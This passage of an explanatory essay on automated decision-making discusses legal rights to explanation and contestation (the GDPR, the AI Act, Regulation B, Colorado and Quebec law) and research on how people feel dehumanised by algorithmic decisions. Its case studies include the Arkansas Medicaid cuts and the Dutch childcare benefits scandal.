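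Seven recipients had more success in a state court by challenging how the state adopted the algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which ran the programme, summarises the case on a page that the court ordered it to publish. In February 2017 the court temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours, but everyone else remained subject to the algorithm. In May 2018 the court ruled that the department's public notice had failed to disclose the nature and significance of the change. It barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule.

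These rulings were based on what the department had failed to tell people, not on any of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Recipients did have one obvious piece of neglected evidence, the nurses' earlier assessments. If a person's condition had not changed but her hours fell by 43%, at least one of the two assessments was probably wrong, though not necessarily the new one. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that when the department considered going back to nurses, the federal Medicaid agency said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

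The department adopted an emergency rule instead. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that order. Two justices dissented, and Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have circumvented the ruling by going to the legislature, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

In 2019 the department introduced a different assessment tool, and three more recipients sued. Each had received 30 to 33 hours of care a week before the department reduced or ended it. Medicaid rules forbid such cuts while a timely appeal is pending, but the three went without services for two to three months after asking to keep them. The department called this a mistake, and restored their care only after they sued or their lawyer contacted it. Even a perfect notice of the cuts would not have replaced the help with washing and dressing that they missed in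 those months. In December 2022 the Eighth Circuit allowed their case to proceed, including one recipient's complaint that her notice was inadequate.

### Who reviews the decision

People who contest an automated decision generally want a human to review it. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because people expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also preferred human reviewers more strongly. The study does not show that human reviewers make better decisions, and people who hope to persuade a reviewer will be disappointed if the reviewer defers to the system.

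Some people never ask for a review. Researchers asked people in the United States and India about applying for public services and appealing against refusals. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* reports that people needed an explanation to contest a decision, but that an explanation alone was not enough. Some were afraid to contest, and others lacked access to legal knowledge. An agency therefore cannot conclude from a low number of complaints that it makes few mistakes.

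### Gaming and cost

Decision-makers object that people will use explanations to game the system. An applicant who learns that income counts might have a relative pay money into her account each month so that it looks like wages. Huang and Grote add that privileged people may be better at this, so explanations could increase inequality.

The risk of gaming is a stronger objection to recourse than to contestation. Freiesleben and colleagues describe successful recourse as changing both the decision and the facts, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. A lender can reduce gaming by recommending changes that make repayment more likely, such as paying off a debt, and by checking that people have made them. Someone who contests a past decision has to prove that a fact was already true, and knowing the formula does not help her produce a genuine bank record. She might forge one, but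 lenders already have to guard against forged documents.

Cost is a more serious problem. The lender would have to train extra models, answer queries and read the evidence people send. But it would train the 100 models only once for each version of its system, not once for each applicant. If it refuses 20,000 people a year, 5% of them contest the decision and each review takes two hours, the reviews will take 2,000 hours a year, or just over one full-time employee's work. Hiring case workers to help all 20,000 would cost far more.

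Critics also ask why automated decisions should meet a higher standard than human ones often do. Some would rather have independent institutions test the models for safety, as regulators do with medicines. Such tests could find faults that no applicant would notice, but they would not find a stranger's missed payment in an applicant's file. Huang and Grote also object that this approach gives individuals no part in challenging decisions about themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and question whether a decision-maker that cannot afford to give people the means to contest its decisions should automate them at all.

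## What the law accepts as an explanation

Laws in many places now require decision-makers to explain automated decisions, but they seldom define what counts as an explanation. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) reports that neither European nor French legislation contains a general definition of explainability. Each law instead describes what the affected person must receive. That description can be read as a criterion of explanation and compared with the four tests.

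### The dispute over the GDPR

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that it would create one. Recital 71 gave their reading some support, since it mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". But recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret the law and are not binding on their own.

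Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued the opposite in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The binding text of Article 22 lists human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision as safeguards, but not explanation. Articles 13 to 15 do require "meaningful information about the logic involved". But Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains people's data, before it has decided anything, so the information can only describe the system. People can use the right of access in Article 15 after a decision, but because that article repeats the same words, the three concluded that it too covered only the system.

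Selbst and Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other rights, and nobody can contest a decision without knowing something about it. They also doubted that explaining the system is so separate from explaining the decision. For the simple lender, the two explanations are nearly the same.

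The dispute affected how much the lender had to tell applicants. Under the narrow reading, it could tell an applicant simply that it scores income and missed payments. Under the wide reading, it would have to explain how her own income and missed payments affected her score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

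CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, but Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and gave only limited information. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Austrian data protection authority then ordered the company to provide meaningful information, and the Federal Administrative Court agreed. CK tried to have the order enforced, but the company still provided nothing more. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

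The Vienna court had a demanding list in mind. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, it thought CK should receive at least:

- the data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

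The intervals matter to anyone who wants to correct an error. If a lender gives the same points to every income between 25,000 and 35,000 euros, an applicant gains nothing by proving that she earns 32,000 instead of 30,000. The Vienna court also wanted a list of other people's scores under the same rule from the six months before and after CK's score. CK could have used that list to check whether the company had treated similar people alike.

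The Court of Justice instead ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK can understand which personal data it used and how. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, adds that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason.

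This standard imposes three of the four tests. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so a plausible account of some other procedure is not enough. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a lender can't meet the standard by sending a refused applicant its program code. It must also help people challenge the decision, which is half of the usability test. The Court did not require the company to justify its rule, so a company could meet the standard with an unjustified rule if it described the rule honestly.

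The ruling's objection is only to complex formulas. A formula such as "your income in thousands minus 10 for each missed payment" is probably simpler than any paraphrase of it. It would be a pity if lenders used the judgment as an excuse to withhold arithmetic that customers could check.

### The Court's hint about counterfactuals

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and CDBF thinks it is a good method.

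A counterfactual alone seems unlikely to meet the Court's main requirement, though. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, and "With an income of 40,000 euros, you would have got the loan" does not tell her that it also counted missed payments. Nor would a counterfactual have explained why CK was refused despite a good score. Someone may have misread the score or used a different one, and advice about how to score higher would only hide the problem. The Vienna court's list of other people's scores might have exposed it.

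### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the Vienna court's list.

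The procedure could make explanations more faithful even when the applicant never sees the secret formula, because an official who has it can compare it with the company's explanation. That requires an official with enough time and expertise. It also requires an applicant willing to litigate, and few people would go as far as CK did over a ten-euro phone contract. Even after the Court of Justice's judgment, the case had to go back to Vienna for a decision, because the Court only interprets the law.

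Under the earlier SCHUFA judgment, a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision if its customers rely heavily on its score. Under the two rulings together, the bureau cannot send an applicant who asks for an explanation to a bank that does not know the formula, or refuse to answer by claiming a trade secret.

### Two further European rights

EU law now has two more provisions on explanation, which cover decisions that the GDPR may miss.

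| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with similar effects that the person considers harmful |
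| What the person can obtain | Meaningful information about the logic, as the Court interprets it | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Review | Under Article 22 | Under the same paragraph | Not included |

The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws. A lender cannot avoid it by having a clerk sign each refusal, because automated processing only has to be part of the assessment. The applicant may also state her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive therefore imposes the tests of understandability and contestability. It connects them better than the GDPR does, because the same lender provides the explanation and the review under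 the same right. Górski also reads a duty of justification into the directive. The text partly supports this, because it covers the assessment of creditworthiness and not only the software's part, but it does not expressly require the lender to defend its criteria.

The directive covers consumer loans but not mortgages or loans above 100,000 euros. It probably would not have helped CK, because a phone contract with monthly payments is not normally a loan.

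Article 86 of the AI Act applies well beyond credit. A job applicant could use it when a recruiter makes the final choice after reading a score, and so could a benefits claimant whose caseworker acted on a system's flag. The decision-maker must explain both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter who rejected a candidate for her own reasons would therefore have to give them. This brings Article 86 closer than the GDPR to requiring a justification, although neither law requires the reasons to be good ones.

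The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. CDBF expects the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to influence how courts interpret the right.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives reasons including missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and CV-sorting software, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

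The regulation does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the article keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows this date as unchanged, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates. The right to an explanation has therefore legally applied for four months.

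In practice, most people will probably have to wait to use Article 86. Article 6, which determines when a system is high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A decision-maker can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody has a claim under Article 86 until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

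The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. Under this rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service on the new starting date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. "Operators" includes the organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. Every system in use today entered service before December 2027, so a literal reading exempts the organisations using them from Article 86 and nearly everything else in the Act. A court might find that reading too broad for a right that belongs to the affected person.

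The exemption can last a long time because, according to the regulation's recitals, it covers later copies of the same type and model if the design stays the same. A lender could buy a credit model in 2029 and still be exempt because the supplier first sold that model in 2027. Disputes are likely over whether retraining a model on new loans changes its design significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

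Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the postponement, points out that decision-makers depend on the supplier's instructions under Article 13 for the information they need to explain a decision. Suppliers do not have to provide those instructions until December 2027, so until then a small employer might want to answer a rejected applicant but have little to tell her.

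The postponement does not apply to the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. It most affects people outside consumer credit whose cases a human also considered, such as many job applicants.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, expects the change to make automated decisions easier. Under the proposal, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

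An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to remove the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It now has to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current Article 22 remains in force until they agree on a text.

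The outcome will affect explanations, because the right in Article 15 depends on Article 22's definition of an automated decision. The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. A rejected applicant who wants an explanation so she can sue might then have to argue about her motives first.

### The reasons American lenders must give

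The United States has no general right to an explanation, but American borrowers had a specific one decades before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must tell refused applicants why, or tell them they may ask. The law applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days to respond and requires it to give specific principal reasons. The regulation expressly rejects "Your score was too low" and references to the lender's internal standards as insufficient.

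The official commentary on Regulation B requires that the reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It does much less to ensure that applicants understand those reasons. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

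It accepts more than one way of choosing them. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the simple lender does this for the woman with an income of 30,000 euros and two missed payments:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average missed payments | Her income points | Her points for missed payments |
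|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 42,000 | 2 | 12 below average | Equal to average |
| All applicants | 36,000 | 0.5 | 6 below average | 15 below average |

The main reason is her income in the first row and her missed payments in the second. The lender can state both when there are only two inputs, but when there are 40 inputs and the letter has room for four reasons, the method determines which reasons she is told. The lender doesn't have to name the comparison group in the letter.

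The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. The first, from May 2022, stated that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. The second, from September 2023, stated that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the official sample form's checklist if it does not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

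The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and the rule on specific reasons stayed in place, so a lender still cannot lawfully give "the algorithm refused you" as its reason. But without the bureau's written view that complexity is no excuse, a borrower may have to persuade a court of that.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

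Colorado's SB 26-189, due to apply from January 2027, extends beyond credit to decisions such as hiring. It combines disclosure with rights to correct data and to have a human reconsider the decision, so it is mainly about contesting decisions. The state's Department of Law is still writing rules that will partly determine how much people learn, and published an interim draft on 6 October 2026.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on that draft by the researcher Kerry Thornhill. An employer that says it considered "employment information" names a category of data but gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If it says her record shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. Thornhill also wants employers to separate the factors behind a system's output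 from their own reasons for acting on it, and to keep records of what human reviewers actually considered. The state has not adopted these proposals.

The example has the same fault as "purchasing history". Both labels can be true, and neither lets the affected person check anything.

### Laws that require a justification

Quebec's law goes further than most of these in requiring private companies to give reasons. Since September 2023, a company that makes an exclusively automated decision about someone must tell her so. If she asks, it must also disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. She can have the data corrected and put her case to a member of staff who can review the decision. Unlike the GDPR, the provision is not limited to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

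Quebec's law lists reasons separately from factors and parameters, which gives an applicant grounds to ask for more than an account of the calculation. But "reasons" could still mean only the causes of the result, and companies will prefer that reading.

European public authorities have a clearer duty to justify their decisions. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) explain in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* that authorities should provide all the factual and legal grounds of an administrative decision, so that the recipient can respond and a court can check whether the decision was lawful. If the same duty had applied to the Robodebt letters, the agency would have had to cite a legal basis for dividing yearly income by 26, which it did not have.

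French law goes further and limits the choice of model. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that a public authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in her case. An agency that cannot do so has to involve a human in the decision or use a simpler system. The ruling, which still applies, is a stricter version of the American bureau's first circular.

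### What people who ask receive

We have much less evidence about the explanations people receive than about the ones they should receive. In a 2022 study of the GDPR right to meaningful information, Dexe, Franke and colleagues had insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. The replies had shortcomings and omissions. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the GDPR's language versions differ, which may lead companies to interpret their duties differently. The customers made their requests before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so insurers may give better explanations now.

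Even companies that try to follow the law may give inadequate explanations. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts who were shown technical explanations of a credit decision found them hard to understand and short of information. If people who know the GDPR well cannot use these explanations to judge whether a lender complied, a refused applicant is unlikely to be able to. The study treats comprehensibility as a legal condition for a valid explanation, and the Court of Justice has ruled the same way.

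Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a legal perspective in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024). Different European laws require explanations to have different properties, and existing methods fall short, especially in producing correct explanations and indicating how confident one can be in them.

Dutch regulators fined Uber partly for telling drivers too little, but the case took years and began with complaints from many drivers. An organisation that sends one person a vague reply runs a much smaller risk of a fine.

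### Scoring explanation methods against Article 86

A company that wants to comply may ask its engineers which explanation method the law favours. Sovrano and colleagues tried to answer this by comparing their ratings of SHAP, LIME and eight other methods with the AI Act. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that name the inputs that mattered and no others, stay stable when the case barely changes, resist manipulation to some extent, and mention few factors. For each method, the overall score is

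S = (faithfulness + robustness + simplicity) / 3

with every property on a scale up to 1. Within robustness, stability counts twice as much as resistance to manipulation. The table applies this formula to their ratings of four methods. DiCE is a program that searches for counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
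| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

DiCE loses points mainly because it can return different counterfactuals each time it runs. Companies that follow the Court's hint could therefore give different advice to two applicants with identical records. They could reduce this problem by using the same random seed for every run, or by giving everyone several counterfactuals.

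The ranking deserves less confidence than the precision of its scores implies. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then changed every one. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not alter which methods ranked highest, but this did not test the ratings themselves. SHAP's high rating for stability depends on the reference population staying the same, and a lender is free to change it. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

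Their assessment also covers only what a method extracts from a model, and Article 86 requires more. A benefits agency could run SHAP perfectly and learn which inputs raised a woman's fraud score. To explain the decision to stop her payments, it would still have to find out what the caseworker did with the score.

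## Dehumanisation: what it means to be decided on by an opaque system

Some people object to an automated decision even when it is accurate, lawful and clearly explained. They say the decision-maker treated them as a number, which critics call dehumanisation. Whether a better explanation would help depends on what the word means and on whether opacity causes the problem.

### Likened to animals or to machines

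In the influential paper *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Haslam argues that people have two ideas of what makes someone human. One covers the traits they think separate humans from animals, such as self-control, civility and moral sense. The other covers traits they see as the core of human nature, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own, even if animals share some of them. When participants in several studies rated personality traits against both ideas, the two sets of ratings were unrelated or negatively correlated.

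Denying that a person has self-control or a moral sense likens her to an animal. This usually expresses disgust or contempt, as when racist propaganda compares people to apes or vermin. Denying that she has warmth, feelings and a will likens her to a machine or an object. People who see her this way are typically indifferent to her, and regard her as passive and interchangeable with others of her type.

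An automated refusal resembles the second form. Nobody at the lender despises the applicant, but the system handles her record like a parcel. Haslam's theory doesn't quite fit, though, because it describes how people see each other, and a model has no view of anybody. Another approach, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines dehumanising someone as treating them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity. By that definition, an organisation can dehumanise people even if none of its staff thinks badly of them.

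Dehumanisation is different from error, unfairness and impersonality, although they often occur together. A bank that records a stranger's missed payment in an applicant's file has made an error, but if it listens to her and corrects the file, it has still treated her as a person. A manager who promotes his nephew is unfair to the rest of the staff, but he doesn't necessarily see them as objects. An examiner who marks anonymous papers is deliberately impersonal, but still reads each student's argument. A decision seems to become dehumanising when the decision-maker ignores something about the person that deserves attention, such as her reasons, her suffering or her ability to answer for herself. People disagree about how much attention a routine loan application deserves.

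### Four complaints and whether opacity causes them

"It treated me like a number" can express at least four complaints. The table shows what would happen to each if the lender fully explained its system and the decision.

| Complaint | With a full explanation | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| You reduced me to a few numbers | It remains, and may get stronger | Taking more facts about her into account |
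| You judged me by what others did | It remains | Evidence about her own case |
| I have no one to answer to me | It remains if no member of staff takes responsibility | A person who has to defend the decision |
| Nobody heard me | It remains, but she knows better what to say | A hearing that can change the result |

The simple lender's formula is completely open and uses two numbers. An applicant who learns this may feel more reduced than before, since she might have imagined that someone had read her whole file. The lender could consider hundreds of facts about her instead, but it would then probably need a model that nobody can follow. So a lender that tries to make applicants feel less reduced can make its system more opaque.

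The complaint about being judged by what others did is an objection to statistical evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. The organiser could therefore sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid. Most people think this would be wrong. One explanation is that the evidence against a spectator would be the same whether or not he had bought a ticket.

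This objection is stronger against some automated decisions than others. The benefits agency's fraud flag concerns something the recipient has or hasn't already done, so there is evidence about her own conduct that the agency could look for. A lender is predicting a default that hasn't happened, and any prediction relies on what other people have done. Even a loan officer who has known the applicant for years draws on experience with other borrowers. But the applicant's missed payments are at least her own acts, and a lender can learn little about her conduct from her postcode.

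Opacity contributes more to the other two complaints. Staff who don't understand a score cannot answer for it, and an applicant who doesn't know what counted against her cannot say much in reply. But a lender could publish its formula and still give applicants no chance to be heard, by refusing all appeals and employing nobody to take calls.

### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, asked people what they thought of automated decisions with different kinds of explanation. In the first of three studies, 19 people in a British city thought aloud about fictional cases, all with bad outcomes for the person concerned. The cases involved loans, promotions, car insurance, frozen bank accounts and passengers removed from overbooked flights. Some came without an explanation, and the rest had one of four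 kinds:

- Input influence showed with plus and minus signs how much each factor counted.
- Sensitivity gave changes that would have led to a better outcome, as a counterfactual does.
- A case-based explanation described a similar person from the past and what happened to that person.
- A demographic explanation gave success rates for groups the person belonged to, such as her age group.

Several participants found the decisions impersonal or degrading. One said sarcastically of an automatic refusal of promotion, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" The remark in the title was a complaint that the system took no account of a man's actual ability and reported only that he could expect to succeed 20% of the time. Another participant objected to a case-based explanation because the earlier employee it cited might have performed badly for reasons unrelated to the new candidate.

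Many of these people objected to what the explanations told them. One found the exact cut-offs in some explanations "mean" and could not see why they were so specific. However, participants tended to accept a refusal more readily when the explanation showed a realistic way to get a different result. They were also more comfortable with judging people by their own past than by other people's.

The two online studies tested whether the kind of explanation affected ratings of justice. When 325 people each saw only one kind (or none) across 12 cases, the kind made little difference. When 65 people saw all four kinds for the same person, they rated case-based explanations lowest, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations. This fits the complaint about being judged by what others did, because a case-based explanation explicitly compares the person with someone else. People may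 have noticed this because they could compare several explanations.

These ratings did not measure dehumanisation. The researchers left out questions about dignity and respect, partly because people in early tests found some of these questions hard to apply to a computer. The evidence on dignity therefore comes only from the 19 interviews, whose participants lived in an affluent university city and were judging what had happened to fictional people.

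### What people think algorithms leave out

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) suggests that people consider algorithms unfair because they expect them to turn qualities into numbers and take those numbers out of context. In the first of its five studies, 199 people read that a company had chosen half its staff for promotion or for dismissal. They rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 out of 7 if managers had chosen and 4.21 if an algorithm had. They thought the algorithm had considered more factors than the managers (7.5 compared with 6.0), but expected it to give less weight to leadership, attitude and potential. Adding more inputs may therefore do little to answer the complaint of being reduced to numbers, unless people believe the system can take account of the qualities they care about.

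The second study tested the effect of using an algorithm separately from the effect of emphasising numbers. The researchers told 1,654 employees of a large university about a new process for deciding on pay, promotions and layoffs. Either an algorithm or a human team would run it, and the description emphasised either numbers, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as leadership. Using an algorithm lowered the fairness rating by 0.17 points, and emphasising numbers lowered it by 0.28. Employees therefore disliked being reduced to numbers even when a human team did it, and the emphasis on numbers seemed to matter at least as much as the use of an algorithm.

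In a study about bonuses, participants thought that letting an algorithm decide was about as unfair when staff could change its results by up to 10% as when they couldn't. They thought it was fairer for staff to decide, with the option of consulting an algorithm.

The last study comes closest to testing opacity. The researchers told 213 students that they would record job interviews and that the best would go on a list for future openings. Either an algorithm or a person would judge the recordings. Half the students also read what the judge would look at, such as past accomplishments, facial expressions and tone of voice, and how much each would count. This information made the human judge seem fairer, but not the algorithm. Students who didn't receive it rated the two about equally fair.

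The students may have been wrong about what the algorithm could do, since the study measured only their beliefs. Even so, it suggests that publishing a list of criteria may not make people feel that a system has considered them properly.

### Experiments that measure dehumanisation and respect

In more recent experiments, researchers have asked directly about dehumanisation or respect. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* that people saw evaluation by an algorithm as lacking respect and dignity, a separate problem from bias.

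*The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants’ Perceptions*, a manuscript from late 2025, reports three experiments with 851 people in total, who imagined applying for a job at a fictional company. They read that either AI software or the human resources team would screen their CVs, then rated how far the company would treat them as objects or tools. On a seven-point scale, ratings were about three quarters of a point higher for the software in the first two experiments and about 0.6 points higher in the third, which involved 392 American job-seekers.

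In the second and third experiments, participants also learned whether they had passed the screening. Those who passed reacted to the software in much the same way as those who failed, so disappointment at rejection does not fully explain the effect. The effect also remained when the researchers accounted for ratings of justice, which supports treating dehumanisation and unfairness as different things.

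Opacity about the criteria cannot easily explain these results, because both job adverts said that the screening would follow the criteria in the advert. But one advert promised "an in-depth screening" by a human team, while the other said that software would select candidates "automatically". Some participants may have been responding to the promise of care rather than to human involvement. A fairer comparison might include a human team that screens each CV quickly, for example in ten seconds.

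Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, found similar effects for promotions and performance reviews, especially at organisations with a collaborative climate. Choi, in an article by CUHK Business School, attributes the feeling of being an object to the combined loss of empathy, transparency and control. If that is right, explaining a decision addresses only the loss of transparency.

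People can also fail to object when a system treats them badly. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40%, but its workers stayed as motivated as the others and considered their treatment equally fair. They reacted less emotionally to its evaluations than to a human's. The researchers warn that this could allow "silent exploitation", because employers would no longer face the anger that usually restrains them.

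### How scores affect the people who use them

Officials can treat people differently after seeing a system's score or forecast for them. Körtner studied caseworkers who saw predictions of how long their clients' cases would last. The caseworkers appeared to put more effort into cases predicted to be short, perhaps because they expected blame if a case took longer than predicted. A client whose case is predicted to be long may get less help because of a number she has never seen. Explaining the number to her would not change the caseworker's incentive.

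Other officials treat scores with caution. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm put too much weight on old data and particular risk factors. They still discussed families as individuals, at least when the score was in the middle of the range.

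Algorithms can also affect how employees treat each other. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,153 people in which those whose managers used algorithms were less inclined to help other workers. In a summary, Fuchs, one of the researchers, attributes this to seeing others more as objects and says it happened even when a human manager worked alongside the algorithm. TUM (2024) describes a comparison in which the effect appeared when algorithms evaluated performance but not when they planned shifts. A similar effect might make officials less kind to the public, but these studies did not test that.

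### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their entitlement later. Over more than a decade, the tax administration's benefits office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or ordered them to repay far more than was reasonable. An algorithm was only one of the causes, although people often describe this as a scandal about an algorithm.

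From 2013, the office used a risk classification model to decide which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from earlier applications and gave each new one a risk score. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher scores. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show why a score was high, so they knew only that something about the application was supposed to be suspicious.

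The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data. The authority also found that the tax administration had kept unnecessary records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens.

Other families came under suspicion without being scored by a model. A special fraud team investigated childminding agencies, and when it suspected an agency, the office stopped payments to the parents who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost payments this way and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. These parents had good reason to complain that officials had judged them by what others did.

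The law then turned small mistakes into large debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, the office demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose childcare costs 12,000 euros, the benefit covers 9,000, and a mother can prove only 2,500 of her own 3,000. A proportionate rule would count the 11,500 euros she can account for, allow her 75% of it, and recover 375 euros, whereas the office would demand all 9,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

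Officials made things worse. They could deny a parent an ordinary payment plan by labelling them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. They told parents who sent in documents that their evidence was incomplete, but often didn't say what was missing. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal found that the office had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

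Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents lost homes, jobs and relationships. The authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, although Statistics Netherlands did not find that this happened more often than in comparable families.

The state has since promised to pay recognised victims at least 30,000 euros each and cancel many of their debts. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Compensation for losses above the standard amount has been much slower, and many parents were still waiting for it that year.

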